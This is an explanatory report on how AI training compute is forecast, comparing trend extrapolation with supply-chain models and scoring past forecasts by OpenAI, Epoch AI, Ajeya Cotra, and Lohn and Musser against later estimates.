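# Forecasting AI training compute: supply-chain models and trend extrapolation

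## What is being forecast, and how the two methods work

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Meta's biggest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, almost fifty times as much as the largest Llama 2 model, according to the company's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

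A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by Epoch AI, counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI is a research institute whose database of models supplies most of the figures that forecasters use. The training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and forecasters try to predict how long that growth can last and how large the largest runs will become. They use two methods. Trend extrapolation extends the growth rate of past training runs into the future. A supply-chain model adds up the chips that factories will be able to make and estimates how many of them one developer can use to train a single AI model.

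Developers want such forecasts because they have to commit money early. Even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets wait months or years for large orders of compute, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

Regulators have a different reason to forecast compute, because some AI laws set thresholds based on it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the initial run. As training runs grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is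 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Companies must also forecast their own training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it expects a model to exceed the threshold, which can happen before training starts.

People who forecast what AI will be able to do often begin with compute, because increases in scale account for about two-thirds of the performance gains in language models over a decade, according to Epoch AI. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* supplies the hardware assumptions for a scenario of very fast AI progress.

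### The training-compute formula

Both methods rest on one piece of arithmetic, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out as a way to estimate the compute of models whose developers do not publish it:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the top speed in the manufacturer's specification. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the usual range for large runs.

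Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case, since Meta published so much about it. The company trained the model on about 16,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was the industry's workhorse in 2023 and 2024. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI gives the length of the run as 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds, and Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent:

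16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 6.2 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total can also be calculated without hardware data. For a model of this type, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two come from running the model forward, and four from working backward through it to correct the parameters. Multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's own figure and is within about 5 percent of the hardware estimate.

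Downtime may explain some of the small gap. During one 54-day period, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from faulty hardware, although the cluster still did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. A forecaster who counts calendar days should therefore use a slightly lower utilization than developers report for the hours when the chips were running.

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. These speeds come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ. The comparison uses 8-bit precision, at which an H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. Two forecasters who agree on the number of H100e can therefore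 still differ by a factor of two in FLOP if one assumes that developers will train in 8-bit and the other assumes 16-bit.

### Trend extrapolation

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart. Its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, which makes a straight line. To extrapolate, a forecaster collects past training runs, plots the logarithm of each one's training compute against its release date, and fits the line

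log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × date

The intercept *a* sets the level and the slope *b* sets the growth rate, so compute multiplies by 10ᵇ each year. A slope of 0.7 means fivefold annual growth, or a doubling every 5.2 months. A slope of 0.6 means fourfold growth and a doubling every six months. The forecaster then extends the line to the year of interest.

Four and five sound close, and over one year they are. Compounding pulls them apart:

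| Years ahead | Growth at 4x a year | Growth at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 64 | 125 |
| 4 | 256 | 625 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,125 |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five years of growth from that level would give about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the lower rate and more than 10²⁹ FLOP at the higher rate.

The attraction of the method is that it needs no knowledge of factories or budgets. It does need the causes of past growth to carry on, or new ones to replace them. Epoch AI has split the trend among frontier models since 2018 into the terms of the formula: peak chip speed grew by about 1.4 times a year, the number of chips by 1.7 times and the length of the run by 1.5 times. For models with data on all three, the combined growth was 4.3 times a year, close to the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. (Utilization improved too, perhaps by 1.1 times a year,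 but on thin data.)

Of these, run length looks least able to keep growing. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer would rather stop and start again with better algorithms. At 1.5 times a year, a 72-day run would grow to a year in about four years. If run length then stopped growing, total growth would drop from 4.2 times a year to about 2.7, unless the number or speed of chips grew faster to compensate. Extrapolating the past trend in a straight line would miss this slowdown.

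### The supply chain, link by link

A supply-chain model starts with factory capacity. Manufacturers build AI chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. They measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers that enter production each month. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Each finished wafer is cut into dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Some have defects, and the fraction that work is called the yield.

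A logic die needs fast access to data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. HBM consists of stacked layers of memory placed right beside the die, and is made by specialist memory companies such as SK Hynix and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one unit. TSMC's version is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and Epoch AI reports that virtually all high-end AI chips use it.

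Every chip needs a full set of parts, so the scarcest part limits how many chips can be made. If one year's supply includes enough logic dies for 10 million chips, enough memory for 5 million and enough packaging for 4 million, the industry will make 4 million chips. Doubling the supply of logic dies would not change that, and doubling packaging would raise output only to 5 million, because memory would then be the limit. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the supply of every component, including those in surplus today, because the bottleneck can move. In 2024 Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks, since the H100s expected that year needed only about 5 percent of the capacity of the TSMC production lines that made their dies.

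The forecaster then accounts for delays between making a chip and using it. Epoch AI assumes that a logic die leaves the wafer factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. A cloud company must then install the chip in a data center, with power and networking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that this took it about three months. At that pace, chips from a wafer finished in early January cannot be used for training until mid-June. Chips last for several years, so the forecaster adds each year's production to the stock already in place.

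The remaining links connect the installed stock to a single model. One developer can use only part of the world's chips, called its compute share. It uses some of that share to serve customers, some for experiments, and the rest for the training run. The forecaster then applies the same formula as for Llama 3.1 405B, using the number of chips in the training run and the length of the run.

Growth factors multiply along such a chain. AI 2027 projected that world AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5 times, so the company's compute would grow about 3.4 times. Errors multiply too, so if a forecaster sets six links each 30 percent too high, the final answer is nearly five times too high. In practice, some links are set too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, but a supply-chain forecast with a narrow range still deserves suspicion.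 The method's advantage is that it gives a reason for each number, so it can show in advance that growth will slow because, for example, packaging plants cannot expand fast enough.

### World compute, a developer's compute and a single run

Compute forecasts involve three quantities that are often confused. World AI compute is the capacity of all the AI chips in operation. One developer's compute is the part of this that a company such as OpenAI can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The compute of a final training run is the number of operations in the run that produced a released model. Capacity is measured in operations per second, so comparing it with a training run requires choosing a period of time. The table uses a full year at 40 percent utilization and 16-bit speed.

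| Quantity | Example | Chips (H100e) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | All AI chips in operation, end of 2025 | about 16 million | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year |
| One developer's compute | OpenAI, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year |
| One final training run | Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total |

The chip counts are from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the Grok 4 estimate is also from Epoch AI. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million of these were in operation; if it takes two, about 12 million were. OpenAI's share of the world total was therefore between 10 and 15 percent.

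The gap between a developer's total compute and the compute used in its final training runs is just as large. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Within research and development, most of the money goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations may be somewhat higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

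The quantities also grow at different speeds. In 2025 the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. A forecaster who applied the chip-sales rate to training runs would be too low by a factor of eight after three years.

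### Scoring a forecast

The error ratio is the forecast divided by the outcome. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 0.5 means it was half the outcome, and 2 means it was double. Because training compute grows by multiplication, 0.5 and 2 count as equally large errors.

Epoch AI illustrated trend extrapolation by starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of May 2020, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projecting training compute forward to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth gives 10²⁵ FLOP, and fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, so the ratios of projected to estimated compute are 0.5 and 1.5. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, the ratios are 0.8 and 1.6. Epoch AI made this check after the fact, with growth rates chosen in 2024, so the check is weak evidence of how well anyone would have forecast in 2020.

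The outcome is often uncertain too. Epoch AI says the estimates in its database could be off in either direction by a factor of 3 for the best documented models, 10 for others, and 31 for models such as GPT-4, where it had to guess the hardware and the length of the run. An error ratio of 0.5 against an estimate that uncertain is not evidence that the forecast was wrong.

Over several years, it matters a great deal which part of a forecast was wrong:

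error ratio after *t* years = (assumed start ÷ true start) × (assumed growth ÷ true growth)ᵗ

A forecaster who has the growth rate right but starts from half the true level has an error ratio of 0.5 every year. If another forecaster starts from the true level but assumes fourfold annual growth when the truth is fivefold, the ratio is 0.8 after one year, 0.51 after three, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. By the fourth year, the second forecast is less accurate than the first.

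The same holds inside a supply-chain model. If the figure for the yield of logic dies is wrong by a constant proportion, every year's forecast shifts equally, but if the growth rate of the component that limits output, such as packaging, is wrong, the error grows with each year of the forecast.

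## Trend lines drawn by OpenAI and Epoch AI, 2018 to 2024

### OpenAI's line of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the training compute of 15 AI systems on a logarithmic chart and fitted a straight line to them. The systems ranged from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two programs from late 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves. The systems in between included other image classifiers, Google's translation system, a speech recognizer and a bot for the video game Dota. OpenAI picked systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute.

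When possible, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise it used the training-compute formula, usually with an assumed utilization of 33 percent. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, which the formula converts to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the growth it was measuring.

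On OpenAI's trend line, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is a factor of about 11.5 a year, though OpenAI rounded it to ten. In a later addendum, OpenAI found that compute doubled about every two years for systems built between 1959 and 2012.

OpenAI argued that new AI chips and new ways of splitting a training run across many chips could keep the trend going. The hardware behind the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, so companies could afford far more of it. Cost and physics would eventually end the growth, but OpenAI thought it a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. It added that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and it did not forecast a figure for any future year.

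### The same line extended to GPT-3

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet by OpenAI's estimate, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 followed 31 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of that date should have been

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(31.3 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the largest figure in its table up to that point. The record for training compute had roughly doubled in two and a half years. The error ratio is almost 300, or about 200 using OpenAI's rounded figure of tenfold growth.

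The figure for AlphaGo Zero is in doubt. Epoch AI's table now gives it as 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 230 times less than OpenAI's estimate implies. Epoch AI may be using a narrower definition that excludes simulating games to produce training data, which took most of the compute for the AlphaGo systems. But OpenAI's trend is also too high when extended from a different system. OpenAI and Epoch AI agree closely on Google's translation system of September 2016, at about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Extending OpenAI's rate from there to GPT-3's release gives more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 170 times too high.

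### The 2022 study

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample of 123 systems, the oldest from 1952. Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on the paper, co-founded Epoch AI, which treats it as the first of its trend studies.

To qualify, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Papers from 2020 onward were too recent to have collected many citations, so the team used its own judgment for those. It estimated compute by the same methods as OpenAI and expected most figures to be accurate within a factor of about two.

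Between 2010 and 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. That is growth by a factor of 4.4 a year, less than half of OpenAI's rate. OpenAI's rate was higher because it covered the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, before growth slowed. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted only their 31 systems from those years, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months.

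The team also fitted a separate line to 16 unusually large systems released from late 2015 on. Training compute for these systems doubled every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1), which is growth of 2.3 times a year. The team first chose the systems by intuition and only afterward justified the choice with a statistical threshold, and it was not confident that large systems formed a separate group. The possible reasons it gave for their slower growth included the chip shortage that began in 2020, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and models that companies had kept secret.

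GPT-4 soon provided a test of both rates. Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, used 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating from that model to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 2.3 times a year and 7 × 10²⁴ at 4.4 times. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the error ratios are 0.13 and 0.34. The 2.3 rate, which was fitted to large models, did worse than the 4.4 rate, which was fitted to all models, even though GPT-4 was the kind of model the 2.3 rate was supposed to describe.

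### The 2024 study

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models since 2010, up from 98. It found that training compute had grown since 2010 by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models, which it chose by much the same criteria as before, and 5.3 a year for frontier models.

A line with a bend in about 2018 fitted frontier compute better than a single straight line. After the bend, compute grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI suggested that early deep-learning experiments had used far less compute than was available, so developers could scale up quickly on small clusters, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

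Training compute for notable language models followed a different trend, growing by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design that nearly all of them now use. Growth among the ten largest slowed to a factor of about 5 a year from mid-2020. Epoch AI also fitted lines to individual companies' biggest models and found annual growth factors of 5.3 for OpenAI, 4.9 for Google DeepMind and 7.1 for Meta. The uncertainty interval for OpenAI ran from 2.5 to 10.2, which is too wide to be much use for forecasting.

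Epoch AI recommended using growth of four to five times a year as the baseline expectation. The table lists its fits alongside the earlier ones. The last column shows how much compute would grow over five years if each rate continued.

| Models and period | Growth per year | Interval | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems, 2012–2017 | 11.5x | – | 200,000x |
| Notable models, 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 3.8–5.3 | 1,600x |
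| Large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 1.6–3.0 | 64x |
| Notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6 | 1,200x |
| Frontier models, 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7 | 4,200x |
| Frontier models after 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9 | 1,300x |
| Frontier models after 2018, with them | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1 | 390x |
| Notable language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2 | 77,000x |
| Ten largest language models, mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3 | 3,100x |

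The intervals are 95 percent for the studies ending in 2022 and 90 percent for those ending in 2024.

### Why the rate depends on the start date and the sample

The effect of the start date is clearest in language models. OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018. Google had trained its translation system with more than 300 times as much two years earlier, so OpenAI could scale up a lot before reaching the limits of existing hardware and budgets. GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1 and came two years later. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3 and used 68 times as much, an increase of 4.5 times a year.

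A trend line for language models that starts in 2017 therefore averages a few years of catching up with later growth at the frontier. Extending the line assumes that the catching up will continue after language models have become the largest models. The same problem can affect trend lines for any group of models that starts small.

A few extreme points can also change the slope of a trend line. AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, were far above other systems of 2017 in the data that Epoch AI used in 2024. Such points make growth look faster if they fall at the end of a series and slower if they fall at the beginning, so including these two cuts the growth rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI left them out because it considered game-playing systems untypical of modern machine learning. That choice is reasonable, but it cannot be justified from the data alone.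 The size of the frontier group hardly affects the result. The rate since 2010 stays between 5.1 and 5.5 times a year for any group from the top five to the top twenty models.

These choices have large effects on long-range forecasts. Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Five years later, the largest run would use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if compute grew 3.3 times a year, 2 × 10²⁹ at 5.3 times and 4 × 10³⁰ at 9.5 times, and all three rates come from the same study. The statistical interval around the preferred frontier rate is 3.6 to 4.9 times a year, and forecasts made from its two ends differ by a factor of less than five over the same period. A forecaster who reports only that interval leaves out most of the uncertainty, which comes from deciding what to fit.

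The same problem appears in Epoch AI's check against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Besides trying the rates it had chosen in 2024, Epoch AI asked what the data would have shown in mid-2020. Notable models had grown 3.2 times a year up to then, and frontier models 6.9 times. From GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, those rates give the following error ratios:

| Model | At 3.2x a year | At 6.9x a year |
|---|---|---|
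| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

These results are respectable for forecasts of about three years, and far better than the extension of OpenAI's line, but they are less impressive than the later check suggests. A rate midway between the two would have come very close to GPT-4's training compute, but a forecaster in 2020 had no particular reason to choose it. The frontier rate was the more natural choice for predicting the largest run, and it was the less accurate of the two.

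### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

OpenAI wrote in 2018 that training compute grew mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI divides the growth in frontier training compute since 2018 into more chips, longer training runs and faster chips. It found that more chips contributed the most, which supports OpenAI's explanation, but by a smaller margin than OpenAI's description might suggest.

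Because the three factors multiply, their contributions have to be compared as logarithms. With the three annual growth rates in that order, the share due to more chips is

log 1.69 ÷ (log 1.69 + log 1.53 + log 1.41) ≈ 0.4

By this calculation, Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth to more chips, 33 percent to longer runs and 27 percent to faster chips. The estimate for growth in chip speed is the most certain, at 1.36 to 1.48 times a year between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Growth in the number of chips is less certain, at 1.5 to 1.9 times a year. Among the five largest models at any time, rather than the ten largest, more chips account for nearly half of the growth.

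The split leaves out utilization, which would account for about 7 percent, because only 22 of the models had an estimate for it.

The breakdown helps a forecaster because growth in the three parts can stop at different times. Using more chips requires more money and more factory output, and several forecasts from 2020 to 2022 estimated how long budgets could grow fast enough. Faster chips depend on new designs. Longer runs take up time, and a developer cannot buy more of it.

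### Why runs may stop getting longer

A developer that wants the best model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting early gives it more time. Starting late gives it better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this choice into a small mathematical model. Suppose the work that a fixed budget can do in a day of training improves at a continuous rate *g*, and the run starts at time *S* and must end at time *T*. The total useful work is proportional to

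e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when the length of the run, *T* − *S*, equals 1/*g*. If a run is longer than that, starting it a little later would gain more from better technology than it would lose in training time.

If only hardware improves, at the 2022 estimate of *g* = 0.28 a year, the longest worthwhile training run is about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms raises *g* to 0.82 and shortens the limit to 1.2 years. Better algorithms affect the limit more than growing budgets do, because a developer can buy more chips and add them to a run in progress but can less easily change the training recipe halfway through.

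In 2025 Epoch AI updated the inputs, estimating that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these two numbers add up to 1.40, which gives a limit of 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the limit would be about 12 months.

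Epoch AI then looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at the time, and found that their training runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 per year. At that pace, training runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

A training run can miss the ideal length by a few months with little loss. With the same inputs, a run of six months or a full year gets about 94 percent as much useful work out of a budget as the ideal run of 8.6 months, and an 18-month run gets about 70 percent. A developer that expects its rivals to release a model soon therefore loses very little by stopping at six months.

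There is also evidence that developers do not make the decision this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a spring 2023 research project, examined 95 past runs. The runs used chips that were two and a half years old on average, and they showed no sign of the trade-off between run length and hardware quality that the model predicts. The longest run lasted six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, but was consistent with the others. In a later reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement during training against the drawbacks of releasing late, but still expected a ceiling of about a year to roughly hold.

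If training runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, the largest run after three years would be 2.7 times smaller than the old trend line implied. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several data centers.

### How far to trust the line

The best argument for extrapolation is that training compute has kept growing through many changes that might have stopped it. The 2022 and 2024 studies found that compute for notable models grew at similar rates, by factors of 4.4 and 4.1 a year, although the 2024 study had more than three times as many estimates. Over those years, developers moved from consumer graphics cards to several generations of specialized AI chips, and the largest models went from recognizing images and playing games to processing language. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that compute for frontier language models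 was growing by a factor of five a year.

According to OpenAI, large training runs between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 chips, and adding more brought diminishing returns. A forecaster who counted only the techniques known at the time might well have predicted a stall. Then researchers found ways to train on larger batches of data and to run many parts of a search in parallel, and training runs kept growing. A trend line allows for new techniques replacing old ones without the forecaster having to predict them.

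A trend line doesn't model the causes of growth, so a close fit to past data is only weak evidence that the trend will last. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 3.0 months across seven large-scale systems, from the first AlphaGo program in 2015 to AlphaZero in 2017. That line explained 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute, compared with 70 percent for the line through all models since 2010. From AlphaZero until early 2022, the compute used to train large-scale models doubled only every 8.7 months, so a forecaster who extended the best-fitting trend in 2018 would have overestimated growth.

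Fitted lines are also slow to reveal a change in growth. In 2024, Epoch AI could only date the frontier slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019. Its method requires at least ten models on each side of a bend, so that a few unusual releases don't create a false one. If growth slows in 2027 because runs have stopped getting longer, the same method can't detect it until at least ten more frontier models have appeared.

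## Forecasts of 2020 to 2022 that limited the trend by money and chips

Training compute can keep growing only while developers can pay for larger runs and buy enough chips for them. In the two years or so before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several forecasters tried to estimate when money or chips would run short. Companies earned little from large language models at the time, so nobody knew how much they would spend on the next model.

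### Cotra's projection for 2025

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a long report on when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world economy profoundly. People call it the biological anchors report, because Cotra estimated the compute such a system would need from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. She also forecast how much compute a developer could afford each year:

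affordable training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

For 2025 she assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, so the error ratio is 0.8.

The error ratio depends on the month used for comparison, because the record for training compute rises in jumps. If the $1 billion refers to the start of 2025, Gemini Ultra is a fairer comparison, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the error ratio is 8.

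H100 rental prices provide a check on each part of the forecast. If a developer rents H100s at $2 an hour and runs them at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, each performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, or 7 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. Grok 4's training compute would then cost about $700 million. Cotra's assumption about spending would be too high by a factor of 1.4 and her assumption about FLOP per dollar too low by a factor of almost two, so the errors would mostly cancel. At $3 an hour, Grok 4 would cost about $1 billion, and both assumptions would be within 20 percent.

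Cotra's forecast for the years before 2025 was less accurate. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasoning. Reaching $1 billion meant doubling the cost of the largest run about every six months, which Cotra thought consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies like Google. She considered it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She included secret runs, so nobody can rule out runs that large, but in 2022 other forecasters still put the largest known runs at around $10 million.

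In August 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, for three reasons. Nvidia's A100 chip, released just after her report, did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100 she had used. Big companies paid only a third to a half of the public rental price. Utilization had also risen from about a third to about a half. Together, these corrections increase the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.

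At $1 billion of spending, the new figure implies a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times the compute used to train Grok 4. Cotra said in the same update that a billion-dollar run by 2025 now seemed a little less likely, because tech companies had lost so much market value. But the revision made the hardware assumption a worse guide to the cost of a training run. The new figure is close to the roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that a $30,000 H100 would provide if it ran at its full 16-bit speed for four years and nothing were spent on servers, networking or electricity.

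In Cotra's forecast, money limits training compute mainly after 2025. She expected that by 2040 an AI company would be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project, using its cash and borrowing against its market value. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take much of that, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run. In the longer term, she capped spending on one run at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a guide.

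Her model therefore has spending double every 2.5 years from 2025, and FLOP per dollar double at the same pace. The largest run would grow by

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.7 times a year

Before 2025 her assumptions imply growth of about five times a year, starting from AlphaStar, a DeepMind game-playing system that used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Her forecast is therefore close to the trend line up to 2025 and far below it afterward. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated fivefold annual growth, so the slowdown she forecast was not yet visible.

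Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that an analyst named Crox found Cotra had underestimated annual growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw compute with improvements in algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a threefold improvement every year. Cotra's forecast of effective compute can therefore be too low even though her projection of raw compute for 2025 is nearly right.

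### When the 2018 trend would run out of money

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser asked how long anyone could afford to keep doubling training compute every 3.4 months, the trend OpenAI reported in 2018. They wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and cost about $450 on Google's TPU v3 chips running at full speed. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOPS-days came to about $1.65 million, although they thought $4.6 million more realistic because no real run reaches full speed. They deliberately chose low costs to avoid exaggerating how soon the money would run out.

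The trend implied that a model trained at the end of 2021 would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days of compute and cost more than $450 million. Within three more years, the cost would have passed that of several famous scientific projects. The last column of the table shows when it would pass them if spending instead grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, roughly the pace from 2020 to 2025, starting from about $700 million for Grok 4.

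| Cost to match | On the 2018 trend | At 2.7x a year from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | October 2022 | 2027 |
| Search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 | 2028 |
| A year of the Apollo program, scaled to today's economy, $450 billion | October 2024 | 2032 |
| US GDP | June 2026 | 2036 |

Falling hardware prices would have delayed this only slightly. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the training cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. The trend is so steep that halving the price of compute delays the crossing by only 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

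### When it would run out of chips

The second limit was the number of chips. Lohn and Musser made an early, crude supply-chain estimate of it, using sales figures because they had no data on factories. The industry shipped 123 million graphics chips in the second quarter of 2021. At that rate, Nvidia's share of about 15 percent came to 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that 37 percent of its chips, about 28 million, also went to data centers. Nvidia had 80 percent of the data-center market, which put the total at about 35 million AI chips a year.

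If chips last three years, data centers would hold about 105 million of them. Lohn and Musser gave each chip a real training speed of 1.63 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which researchers had achieved on the A100. The whole fleet, working on one model for three years, could then perform

105 million × 1.63 × 10¹⁴ × 95 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The trend line reaches that level in December 2025. To finish by then, the run would have had to start at the end of 2022 and use every AI chip in every data center.

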